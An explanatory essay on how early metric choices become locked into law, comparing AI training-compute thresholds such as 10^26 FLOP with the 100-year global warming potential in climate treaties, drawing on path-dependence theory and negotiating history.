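# How early metric choices become locked into AI regulation and treaties

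## What a regulatory metric is, and when it counts as locked in

A regulatory metric is the quantity that officials measure when they apply a law or treaty, such as the speed of a car, the alcohol in a driver's blood, or the tonnes of greenhouse gas a country emits. Lawmakers usually want something they can't measure directly, like safe roads or a stable climate, so they pick a number that tracks it. That number can stay in the law or treaty long after the reasons for picking it have weakened.

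In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, offered governments a way to compare methane and other gases with carbon dioxide. The comparison depends on how many years of warming one counts, and the panel gave figures for 20, 100 and 500 years. Climate treaties adopted the 100-year horizon, and countries still use it to report their emissions more than thirty years after the panel offered it. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. That threshold is only three years old, but later American laws already use the same one.

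### Metric, threshold and proxy

In the executive order, the metric is training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The threshold, the value at which a legal duty begins, is 10^26 operations. The distinction matters because a threshold that is too high and a metric that measures the wrong thing need different fixes.

Some metrics have no threshold. Global warming potential (GWP), the climate metric, works more like an exchange rate. It expresses the warming influence of a gas over a chosen period relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's fifth assessment report gives methane a value of 28 over 100 years (GWP100), so a country that emits 1,000 tonnes of methane enters 28,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in its accounts. That value determines how much credit a government earns for cutting methane instead of carbon dioxide.

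Both metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what a rule is meant to control. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in which a speed limit of 55 miles per hour stands in for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 65 and others dangerously at 40, so the limit prohibits some safe driving (it is overinclusive) and permits some dangerous driving (it is underinclusive). But drivers and police can apply it more easily than an instruction to "drive safely", whose meaning they would often dispute, so a proxy that gets some cases wrong may still be the best rule available.

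New technology can make a legal definition that already fit imperfectly stop working altogether. In 1992 the US Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes. It passed an Act that put a royalty on devices that copy "digital musical recordings", and defined that phrase to exclude anything on a computer hard drive. When the record industry later sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, and acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

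Bad wording does not always last, though. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union developed a missile that flew an orbital path but came down before completing one orbit. The proxy had failed, but it was not locked in, since the Soviets agreed in 1979 to a ban that explicitly covered such missiles. A metric is locked in when it persists because changing it would take a lot of money or effort, or because someone can block the change, even though people know of one that would serve the purpose better.

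### Counting training compute

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training consists of running text through the model and nudging the parameters so that it predicts the text better. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a common rule of thumb gives the total:

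training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from simple counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

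That is a little under two thirds of 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and about a sixteenth of the American 10^26. With the same number of parameters, a developer would cross the European line at about 24 trillion tokens and the American one at about 240 trillion. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active part enters the sum.)

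FLOP measures an amount of work, and people easily confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the conversion for Nvidia's widely used A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 33,000 of these chips running for a week, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Executive Order 14110 used total FLOP for models and FLOP per second for computing clusters.

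Heim and Koessler defend training compute on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it cheaply, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. It also rises with cost, so rules based on it tend not to cover small firms. They still call it an "imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

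### What revising a metric can mean

Lawmakers can revise a metric at three levels, some much harder than others. The easiest is to update a value. According to the *Common metrics* page of the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC), the parties decided in 2013 to use the warming potentials in the IPCC's fourth assessment report from 2015 onwards. At their 2022 conference, they agreed in the UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence* to switch to the fifth report's values by the end of 2024 and to consider another update by 2028. Both decisions kept the 100-year horizon. The AI counterpart would be to change the threshold from 10^26 operations to another number.

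A deeper revision changes a parameter within the metric. If governments added up methane's warming over 20 years instead of 100 (GWP20), the fifth report's figure would be 84 rather than 28, and the reported emissions of a country with many cattle or gas wells would rise sharply. For training compute, the comparable question is which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run on general text. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns that run, and that later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute when they wrote. A recital in the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer near the threshold could therefore owe duties under the recital's broader count that it would not owe under Heim and Koessler's.

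Replacing the metric is the largest change. Climate negotiators could replace GWP with global temperature potential, which compares gases by the temperature change they cause at a chosen date. The 2022 text lets countries report it, but only as a supplement. AI regulators could test what a model can do instead of measuring compute. A metric may be updated regularly at the lightest level but stay fixed at the other two, so frequent updates are weak evidence about whether it is locked in.

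### Why early choices last

Economists have a theory of lock-in, and its standard example is the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, described how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to keep the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and at the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival designs soon eliminated the jamming, and some had a more sensible layout, but by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY.

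David's explanation centers on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first taught on the Remington keyboard. The skill was most valuable on a machine with the same layout. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new QWERTY machine made the skill more worth learning. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

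Legal metrics probably work in a similar way. A legislature can change a number by amending one line, much as a manufacturer could rearrange the keys on a keyboard, but it takes far longer to convert the inventories, contracts and software that rely on the number and to retrain staff.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the general case, in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Chance events can then lock an economy into an unpredictable path that is not necessarily efficient and is hard to change with ordinary taxes and subsidies. A standard illustration uses an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is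 3/4. The hundredth draw changes the share of red by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but its final value depends heavily on the first few draws and will probably differ if the experiment is run again. If the chance of drawing the leading colour is made sufficiently higher than its share of the urn, one colour eventually takes over practically the whole urn.

A choice, including the keyboard layout, can last without being a mistake, as Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). It may have been as good as any other, or it may have turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known, which is cause for regret but not an error. They see a real failure only where people could have recognised and reached a better arrangement and did not, and they doubt that this happens often. If switching would cost more than it brings, keeping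 the existing arrangement is efficient. They also dispute the facts of the QWERTY story, which leaves the favourite example of lock-in in some doubt. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that their classification of these cases was at best "of limited usefulness" for studying history, and misleading for policy.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson grants that the criticism has considerable merit for markets but denies that it carries over to politics. An investor who spots a better product can profit from it, but nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. Politics also lacks prices that would show when a law is working badly. The burdens of a change are felt at once, while its benefits tend to arrive after the next election and go to somebody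 else. Legislators also make rules hard to undo on purpose, to bind opponents who may succeed them, and groups that hold authority can use it to widen their own advantage. As people build their plans around a rule, it becomes harder to abandon.

Pierson's argument is general, and he does not test it on a regulatory metric. He does mention one reversal, the British government's shift to metric units. A state can order everybody to change at once, which a market might never do. Pierson thinks the shift worked because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was coordination, and he expects few such changes where switching is expensive. He also concedes to his critics that, for policy purposes, the right standard is probably whether anyone could have done better, a standard that bears on any proposal for reform.

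### Collingridge's dilemma

Path dependence explains why late changes are hard. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that early changes are hard too, for a different reason. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his explanation that while a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences". By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes part of this later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and have an interest in its continuing.

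The AI thresholds closely fit the early half of the dilemma. In 2023 no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, so a different number would have upset almost nobody, but there was little evidence for choosing one. A year later, Heim and Koessler still found high uncertainty about the risk from models of a given size, and did not think it was obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But they also bring smaller firms under the rules, and models above the threshold may prove fairly harmless, which are reasons to raise it. For such situations, Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later and keeping several options open.

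### Four questions to ask of a lasting metric

Persistence is easy to observe, and lock-in takes an argument. Four questions supply most of it.

1. Does anyone know of a better metric for the stated purpose? The purpose has to come first. Training compute is a crude guide to the safeguards a model needs and a more defensible guide to which models deserve a closer look. "Better" also includes being measurable in time. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of capability track risk more closely, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet.
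2. What would switching cost? The bill may include new software, retraining, renegotiated targets and a break in the historical record. This is where Liebowitz and Margolis's objection bites, since a metric can be locked in and still not be worth changing.
3. Who can block a change? A treaty conference that works by consensus gives every member a veto. An agency with delegated power, meaning authority from the legislature to alter part of a law without passing a new one, may need to persuade far fewer people.
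4. Who gains from the present metric? Those who gain have a reason to defend it. That alone does not show that they chose it or that they are what keeps it in place, so the claim needs evidence of what they did.

If the answer to the first question is no, the metric has simply lasted, and it may have lasted for good reasons. Stability is useful in an accounting unit because a change in the conversion factor for methane changes a country's reported emissions even if its herds and gas wells have stayed the same. A metric may also still suit its purpose. Climate Analytics' *Greenhouse gas accounting metrics under the Paris Agreement* defends GWP100 on this ground, arguing that governments that use it to interpret the agreement's emissions goal remain fully consistent with the agreement's temperature goal. On this view, the 100-year horizon survives because it strikes a reasonable balance between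 short-term and long-term warming, rather than because of lock-in.

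## How the 100-year global warming potential entered climate treaties

A treaty can cover several greenhouse gases without comparing them if it sets a separate limit for each. Developing countries, negotiating as the G-77 and China, proposed this in 1997, according to *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), a history of the talks written for the UN climate secretariat. They wanted separate 15% cuts in carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. The European Union wanted a 15% cut in the three gases combined as a single "basket", so that a country could cut less of one gas if it cut more of another. A basket needs an exchange rate, because somebody has to decide how much more methane a country must cut to make up for cutting one tonne less of carbon dioxide.

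Baskets of gases appealed to governments mostly for economic reasons. Carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas, so cutting it affects an entire industrial economy, while methane from a coal mine or a gas well may be much cheaper to stop. Skodvin (1999) points out in *Making climate change negotiable* that a common scale let a government accept the climate problem without accepting cuts in carbon dioxide in particular. This mattered especially to the United States, where she expected cuts to be costly. In her account, political demand for a conversion method was so strong that policymakers endorsed the first one almost at once.

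The IPCC's *Climate Change* (1990) modeled the global warming potential on the ozone depletion potential, which the Montreal Protocol already used to compare chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### The formula and its horizon

For a horizon of H years, the global warming potential of a gas is:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ F_CO₂(t) dt

F(t) is the radiative forcing that one kilogram of a gas released today still exerts t years later. Radiative forcing is the change the gas causes in the balance of energy entering and leaving the lower atmosphere, in watts per square metre. It depends on how strongly the gas absorbs heat and how much of the kilogram remains in the air. The integral adds up this forcing from release (0) to the horizon (H). Dividing methane's total by carbon dioxide's gives methane's GWP. A 100-year horizon gives every year up to the hundredth equal weight and ignores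 all forcing after that.

Keith Shine, a meteorologist, led the IPCC's 1990 chapter on radiative forcing. His slides for a UN event, *Historical Overview and Background*, list methane's global warming potentials from the panel's second report of 1995, which are 56 over 20 years, 21 over 100 and 6.5 over 500. A table in the slides multiplies these values by the roughly 300 million tonnes of methane that human activity released in 1990, by the IPCC's estimate at the time, and compares the results with that year's 26,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

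| Horizon | Methane's GWP | Methane in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | As a share of CO2 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 56 | 16,800 | 65% |
| 100 years | 21 | 6,300 | 24% |
| 500 years | 6.5 | 1,950 | 7.5% |

Methane absorbs heat strongly but has an atmospheric lifetime of only 10 to 12 years. Carbon dioxide absorbs much less per kilogram, but part of it stays in the air for centuries. If methane decays exponentially with a lifetime of 12 years, it exerts about 81% of its total forcing in the first 20 years and practically all of it in the first 100. Methane's global warming potential is its forcing added up over a chosen horizon, divided by that of the same mass of carbon dioxide. Lengthening the horizon from 20 to 100 years therefore raises the numerator by less than a quarter, while the denominator roughly triples. Extending it to 500 years adds almost nothing to the numerator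 and triples the denominator again.

The choice of time horizon can decide which project a government funds. Suppose it can afford either a project that prevents a tonne of methane or one that prevents 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the tonne of methane counts as 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the methane project is better. Over 100 years it counts as only 21, so the methane project is worse, and over 500 years it is far worse. The horizon also affects how much a country appears to pollute. Skodvin reports that the total emissions of New Zealand, which emits a lot of methane, fall by 70% when the horizon changes from 20 to 500 years.

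The formula compares accumulated forcing rather than temperature itself, so two packages of cuts with the same CO2-equivalent total can lead to different temperatures after 100 years. Later critics stressed this problem.

### From three candidates to a treaty rule

The IPCC presented the GWP hesitantly in 1990. It wrote that there was "no universally accepted methodology" for combining the relevant factors into one number, and that it had used a simple approach to illustrate the difficulties. Methane's GWP was 63, 21 or 9 over the three horizons, which the IPCC called "candidates for discussion" without "any special significance". It suggested that a horizon of 100 years or more could suit the study of sea-level rise, and that a few decades could suit short-term effects, since continents respond quickly to forcing. But it needed one horizon for a worked example, and it used 100 years in both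 the chapter and the summary for policymakers. On that basis, carbon dioxide accounted for 61% of the effect of 1990 emissions and methane for 15%.

Two years later the panel was even more cautious and left out methane's indirect effects, such as the ozone it helps to form, because it found them too uncertain. For the time being, this left only a direct 100-year value of 11. The panel also wrote that no single time horizon was ideal for every use.

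These passages reached the diplomats through *Methodologies to Calculate the Contributions of Different Gases to Climate Change* (1993), a note by the secretariat of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, the UN body preparing for the first meeting of the parties to the new climate convention. The secretariat asked delegates which horizon might be most appropriate, "20, 50, 100, 500 years or other", and said that not all such questions were purely scientific. It also warned that policymakers would soon need agreed values that were simple to use. The only table of values in the note's main text gave just the 100-year figures.

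The United Nations (1994) circulated a draft decision that would have invited the IPCC to supply values for all four time horizons. According to a United Nations note of January 1995, countries could use GWPs in their national reports until the parties decided the matter at their first conference. Negotiators then prepared a recommendation, also in the United Nations records, that specified the 100-year horizon.

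The parties adopted that wording in Berlin in spring 1995, as decision 4/CP.1. According to the UNFCCC's chronology, it let countries choose whether to use GWPs. Those that did should use the 100-year values from a 1994 IPCC special report, and could add another time horizon. In 1996, in decision 9/CP.2, the parties moved industrialised countries to the values in the IPCC's second report and decided that any use of GWPs should be based on the 100-year horizon, though using GWPs was still optional.

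The Kyoto Protocol made global warming potentials (GWPs) compulsory for countries with emissions targets. During the negotiations, according to Depledge, the European Union, the Czech Republic and a group that included Hungary specifically asked for the 100-year horizon. The United States preferred to let the first meeting under the protocol choose the values, taking the IPCC's 100-year figures into account. Other delegations worried that this would mean signing targets without knowing their size. The G-77 and China opposed GWPs altogether, citing scientific uncertainties, and the convention's scientific advisory body still thought agreement premature in October 1997. The G-77 and China gave way on 3 December, eight days before the conference adopted the protocol.

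Article 5.3 of the protocol requires countries to use the GWPs that the IPCC has accepted and the conference of the parties has agreed on. It also provides for regular review and revision. Delegates wanted to use better science as it arrived, but they also wanted to know what they had promised. After consulting the European Union, the United States proposed wording under which a revision would affect only later commitment periods. New Zealand then had the word "adopted" inserted, so that a revision would affect only targets that governments adopted after it.

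In a separate text, decision 2/CP.3, the conference reaffirmed the second report's 100-year GWP values. Negotiators had written the GWP itself into the protocol, so replacing the metric would have required an amendment. A later conference could change the horizon or the values by a decision, but not for targets already in force.

### Why 100 years?

Depledge records who asked for the 100-year horizon but no argument for it. She reports that the G-77 and China objected to the uncertainty of global warming potentials in general, not to the number of years. By the time the parties discussed the subject in the Kyoto talks, they had already used the horizon in two decisions, and most of the remaining disagreement was about when to fix the values and how to revise them.

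Shine, who calls himself partly "to blame" for the global warming potential (GWP), sees no compelling scientific argument for choosing 100 years over the other horizons. He asks whether negotiators at Kyoto simply chose "the middle value of those available". He also suggests that the world's use of the GWP is arguably an "accident of birth", since it was the only metric that the IPCC had assessed and could offer policymakers at the time. Skodvin calls the horizon "arbitrarily chosen", and Tanaka, Tol and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Global Warming Potentials with Historical Temperature*, write that the choice was made "without any clear scientific argumentation".

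The middle-column explanation is plausible but still a guess. In the IPCC's tables, 100 years was the middle of three columns. It was also the middle of the five horizons (20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 years) in NOAA's *Radiative Forcing of Climate*, a chapter of the 1991 international ozone assessment. But the list that the secretariat gave negotiators in 1993 had four horizons, so none was in the middle.

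Climate Analytics, a research institute, defends the 100-year horizon as a balance between short-term and long-term warming, and holds that the parties adopted it for that reason after the IPCC had assessed the alternatives. There is a reasonable argument for a horizon between 20 and 500 years. A 500-year horizon would make methane look unimportant and could allow faster warming in the coming decades. A 20-year horizon would make methane cuts so valuable that countries could emit more carbon dioxide, causing more warming later.

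The Climate Analytics claim is harder to support as history. It was written after the Paris Agreement of 2015, some two decades after the choice, and it dates the adoption to 1996, although the parties had specified 100-year values in Berlin a year earlier. Some evidence supports it. The IPCC wrote in 1992 that the choice of horizon "need not be totally arbitrary", and *Global Warming Potentials*, a section of the IPCC's 2001 report, refers readers to a 1994 report for the reasons behind the various horizons. Skodvin reproduces a table from the 1991 ozone assessment that matches horizons to purposes, with about 100 years for the maximum change in temperature and 20 to 50 years for the rate of change. Delegates could therefore have made a reasoned choice, but they would have had to say which kind of climate change they most wanted to prevent, and Kyoto had no specific climate target. For the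 same reason, Shine thinks it is hard to call the 100-year GWP either suitable or unsuitable for the protocol.

Both accounts may be partly true, since a delegate who picked the middle column may well have seen it as a balance. But there is no sign that delegates compared how the three horizons would affect the climate before picking one. Tanaka and colleagues describe their study as the first to test GWPs against past temperatures. They published it more than a decade after Berlin and found that a horizon of about 44 years worked best for methane. Familiarity probably also helped the 100-year horizon, because the IPCC had used it as its example in 1990 and the secretariat's only table in 1993 was based on it. On the whole, the record fits a choice made for convenience better than a deliberate one. It does not point to a country that picked the horizon for its own benefit, although a country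 with many cattle had an obvious reason to prefer a long one.

### What the common unit made possible

IISD, a research institute that reported on the Kyoto talks, recounts that industrialised countries agreed there to reduce their overall emissions of six gases by at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. With a common unit, each country's commitment could be a single quantity of CO2-equivalent, its "assigned amount". For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 1990, including 20 million of methane, and promised a 5% cut could emit an average of 95 million tonnes a year, or 475 million over the five years. If the parties had used methane's 20-year value of 56 instead of its 100-year value of 21, the same methane would have counted as 53 million tonnes. The 1990 total would have been 133 million and the assigned amount about 633 million, although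 the country's actual emissions were the same. The best way to meet the target would probably have changed too, since each tonne of methane the country eliminated would have counted for much more.

The unit also let countries trade emission reductions without distinguishing between gases. Under emissions trading, a country that stayed below its assigned amount could sell the difference to another, and the buyer did not need to know which gas the seller had cut. Countries could also earn credit for individual projects in other industrialised countries, through joint implementation, and in developing countries, through the clean development mechanism. A project that prevented 1,000 tonnes of methane emissions would count as a saving of 21,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Under the other two horizons, it would have counted as 56,000 or 6,500 tonnes. Skodvin describes the GWP as the foundation of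 all three mechanisms.

Governments and investors now had reasons to want a stable conversion factor. An investor who financed a methane project at a value of 21 would lose money if the parties lowered that value halfway through, and a government that had planned its cuts around 21 might miss its target. Article 5.3 protected both from a change in the middle of a commitment period. The parties were also slow to update the values used in ordinary reporting. In 2002, a year after the IPCC had published new values, they decided that industrialised countries should keep using those from 1995.

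## Why the 100-year global warming potential survived its critics

Scientists have argued about the global warming potential ever since the IPCC introduced it. *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007), a section of the IPCC's fourth assessment report, lists five simplifications behind the formula and notes that critics had challenged all of them, but still recommends the metric for long-lived gases. In 2018 governments chose the 100-year version again when they wrote the reporting rules for the Paris Agreement.

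### What the critics object to

Two countries can report the same CO2-equivalent total and still warm the planet by different amounts at different times. According to *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates* (Sarofim and Giordano, 2018), a pulse of methane has its greatest effect on temperature about ten years after release, and 4% of that peak effect remains after a century. The effect of carbon dioxide peaks after about 18 years, and 51% of it remains after a century. A government that cuts methane in exchange for emitting more carbon dioxide therefore causes less warming for a few decades and more afterwards, even if the two cancel out exactly in its accounts.

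As the IPCC summarises it, the climate researcher Brian O'Neill argued in 2000 that emissions with equal global warming potential (GWP) totals should match only in the temperature change added up over time after a pulse of emissions, and only under particular assumptions. Jan Fuglestvedt and colleagues gave an idealised example in 2003, which Shine later showed to UN negotiators. They compared a cut in carbon dioxide with methane cuts of the same nominal size, converted using the 20-, 100- and 500-year GWPs. The temperature paths differed for centuries.

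Abernethy and Jackson (2021), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons*, cite a temperature gap of as much as 0.17 °C between pathways with identical GWP100 totals, about a third of the difference between the Paris Agreement's goals of 1.5 and 2 °C. In their test against past temperatures, Tanaka and colleagues replaced the methane that people had emitted since 1890 with its supposed equivalent in carbon dioxide. With the 100-year value, the modelled temperature in 2000 was 0.13 °C lower, against total warming of about 0.7 °C, so GWP100 undervalued methane over that period.

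Critics also object that the time horizon is a value judgement inside a number that looks like a physical constant. The choice of horizon depends on how much people care about the 2040s compared with the 2140s, which no measurement of the atmosphere can settle. Sarofim and Giordano note that the IPCC conceded in its fifth report that science gives no reason to prefer 100 years, but an official who looks up methane's value of 28 in a table doesn't see that it depends on this choice.

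The third objection gained force in 2015, when the Paris Agreement set a temperature goal. GWP100 contains neither a temperature limit nor a date. Stephen Smith and colleagues had argued in 2012 that peak temperature depends on cumulative emissions of long-lived gases but on the *rate* at which countries emit short-lived ones (abstract reprinted in Beef Central, *Scientific papers highlighting problems with GWP100*, 2024). On this view, methane released today adds less to the peak than methane released shortly before it, but GWP100 gives both the same weight. Smith and colleagues proposed capping cumulative emissions of long-lived gases and separately limiting the emission rate of short-lived ones.

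### A rival that measures temperature

Shine helped to design the main alternative. The global temperature change potential (GTP), which he and colleagues put forward in 2005, is:

GTP(H) = ΔT_gas(H) ÷ ΔT_CO₂(H)

ΔT(H) is the change in global temperature H years after the release of one kilogram of a gas. GWP adds up the forcing over the whole period, so it retains methane's strong early effect. GTP takes only the temperature at the end, by which time most of methane's warming has gone. *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges* (2023), which compares several metrics, uses these values for methane and for nitrous oxide, a gas that stays in the air for more than a century:

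| Metric | Methane | Nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|
| GTP, 100 years | 4 | 234 |
| GWP, 100 years | 28 | 265 |
| GTP, 20 years | 67 | 277 |
| GWP, 20 years | 84 | 264 |

Switching from GWP100 to GTP100 cuts methane's value by a factor of seven but nitrous oxide's by only about 12%, so the dispute over metrics is almost entirely about short-lived gases.

Global temperature change potential (GTP) is closer to the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, but calculating it requires a climate model, which makes the result less certain. Abernethy and Jackson put methane's 100-year GTP at 5.4 rather than 4. GTP also needs a time horizon, so switching to it would still require a value judgement about which horizon to use.

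The critics also disagreed about which way to correct GWP100, though they agreed it was flawed. Sarofim and Giordano describe researchers and campaign groups who wanted more weight on the 20-year horizon, which makes methane count for more, and governments that suggested GTP100, which makes it count for much less. The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert argued in 2014 that people had greatly exaggerated the benefits of cutting methane early, largely because of faulty methods of comparison.

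### Letting the temperature goal set the horizon

Abernethy and Jackson tried to derive the horizon from the treaty's own purpose. If the aim is to keep peak temperature below a limit, they argue, each gas should count according to its contribution up to the year of the peak. They took 213 scenarios from an IPCC database in which temperature reaches a peak this century, produced by ten different models, and fitted a straight line:

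year of peak = 68 × peak warming in °C + 1943

In this projection, a peak of 1.5 °C arrives in 2045 and a peak of 2 °C in 2079. Those dates are 24 and 58 years after 2021, when the paper was written. Methane's GWP is 75 over the shorter horizon and 42 over the longer one, compared with 28 over 100 years. If the linear trend continues, a 100-year horizon corresponds to a peak of about 2.6 °C, well above either goal.

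This horizon is better reasoned than 100 years, but much less stable. The 90% range for the 1.5 °C horizon runs from 7 to 41 years, which puts methane's value between 54 and 107. Abernethy and Jackson concede that no physical mechanism makes the relationship a straight line. The horizon also shrinks as the peak approaches. With 2045 as the end point, it fell from 24 years in 2021 to 19 in 2026. Methane's value would therefore rise every year, and governments would find it awkward to write a ten-year target in such a unit. Abernethy and Jackson make no claim about which metric to use after the peak, and they welcome the Paris parties' agreement on a single metric as a step towards standardisation.

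### The case for leaving it alone

If GWP100 is the wrong exchange rate, using it should waste money. *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* (Tanaka, Boucher and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much. Its model finds the cheapest mix of cuts in carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide that meets a temperature target. The ratio of the methane price to the carbon dioxide price along that path is, by construction, the ideal metric. The team then ran the model with GWP100 instead and compared the costs.

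On a path that stabilises at 2 °C, GWP100 raised the total cost of cutting emissions up to 2200 by 1.4% compared with the ideal. On a path that greatly overshoots 1.5 °C before returning to it, the increase was 4.0%. GWP20 cost more than GWP100 on every path, and its increase on the large-overshoot path was 10.9%. GTP100 added over 10% except when the discount rate was very low. So both of the metrics that campaigners and some governments proposed would have been more expensive than GWP100. The study used a simple global model without regions or sectors, so it can't show which countries would pay.

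Sarofim and Giordano suggest that the metric has little effect on costs in many models because the methane cuts in those models are mostly either cheap, like stopping gas leaks, or expensive, like reducing emissions from livestock digestion. Suppose that carbon dioxide costs $50 a tonne, and that a company can cut methane by fixing a leak for $500 a tonne, while a farmer would have to spend $8,000 a tonne. With methane valued at 28, emitting a tonne costs $1,400, so the company fixes the leak and the farmer does nothing. With methane valued at 84, emitting a tonne costs $4,200, and both make the same choices. At GTP100's value of 4, emitting a tonne costs only $200, so the company leaves the leak alone. Sarofim and Giordano warn that such models may leave out obstacles other than price, and effects on who bears the cost.

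Sarofim and Giordano estimated the discount rate implied by a 100-year horizon. A discount rate is the percentage by which a future loss counts for less with each year of delay. They modelled the temperature change and economic damage from a pulse of each gas, then discounted the damage at many different rates. Methane's damage relative to carbon dioxide's matched its GWP100 value at a rate of 3.3%, with a middle range of 2.7% to 4.1%. Analysts of climate damage often use rates of that size. A 20-year horizon implied a rate of 12.6%. At 3.3%, a loss of $100 fifty years from now counts as about $20 today, and at 12.6% it counts as about 27 cents.

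Nothing in the negotiating record suggests that delegates had a discount rate in mind when they picked 100 years, so this finding can't explain their choice. But it does suggest they were fairly lucky that an arbitrary number turned out to be reasonable. Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar argument about the QWERTY keyboard.

Governments have also made promises in this unit, and changing the value assigned to methane can change whether they have kept them. Suppose a country that emits 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane promises a 10% cut, then reduces its carbon dioxide to 56 million tonnes and leaves its methane alone. If a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country's total falls from 98 million tonnes to 84 million, a 14% cut that meets the promise. If it counts as 84 tonnes, the total falls from 154 million to 140 million, which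 is only a 9% cut. *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (Gillenwater, 2010) compares changing the value to moving the net after someone has kicked the ball.

*When you wish upon a (GWP) star*, an article on the governance of climate metrics, raises the same worry about emissions trading schemes designed around GWP100, because it is unclear how a new metric would affect them or whether the effects would be fair. Climate Analytics adds that a different metric could make parts of the Paris Agreement inconsistent with one another. For example, the cuts needed to meet the agreement's goal of net zero emissions depend on how methane is converted into carbon dioxide equivalent.

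These are good arguments against changing the metric while a target is in force, but weaker ones against changing it for the next target, which is when the Kyoto negotiators had planned for revisions to apply.

### Which parts moved

The IPCC revised its global warming potential values repeatedly, but the metric and its 100-year horizon did not change. Comparing Gillenwater's table of the IPCC's methane figures with the UNFCCC's chronology of its rules shows that even the revised values were slow to reach national reports.

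| IPCC report | 20-year value | 100-year value | Use in reporting under the climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 56 | 21 | From 1996 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | Skipped |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | Industrialised countries, from 2015 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 (fossil methane 30) | All countries, by the end of 2024 |
| 2021 | 81.2 | 27.9 (fossil methane 29.8) | Parties to consider an update by 2028 |

The IPCC revises the values as laboratory results and estimates of gas lifetimes improve. New estimates for carbon dioxide also change the values for every other gas, because those are calculated relative to carbon dioxide. The 2007 values took eight years to become compulsory for industrialised countries, and the 2013 values took eleven years to become compulsory for everyone. The IPCC had replaced the 2013 values by then.

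The parties' updates raised methane's official value by a third, from 21 to 28, but left unchanged the choices that affect it more. Moving to a 20-year horizon would have tripled the value, and moving to GTP100 would have divided it by seven.

The IPCC gives methane from fossil fuels a higher value than other methane because it breaks down into carbon dioxide in the air, adding to the carbon already in circulation. In 2021 the parties to the Paris Agreement also chose to exclude this higher value from their rules, so a tonne of methane from a leaking gas well counts the same as a tonne from a cow.

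Old values can remain in use in one part of a system after another part has adopted new ones. Since 2021, projects in the UNFCCC's clean development mechanism have had to calculate their credits with the lowest 100-year value from any IPCC assessment report. For methane that appears to be 21, the figure from the 1990s, although national inventories now use 28. The rule at least prevents a project from getting more credit because the conversion factor changed.

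### What the Paris rule allows

In December 2018, the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted decision 18/CMA.1. Paragraph 37 of its annex requires each country to report its total emissions using the 100-year values from the IPCC's fifth report, or 100-year values from a later report "as agreed upon by the CMA", the conference of the parties to the Agreement.

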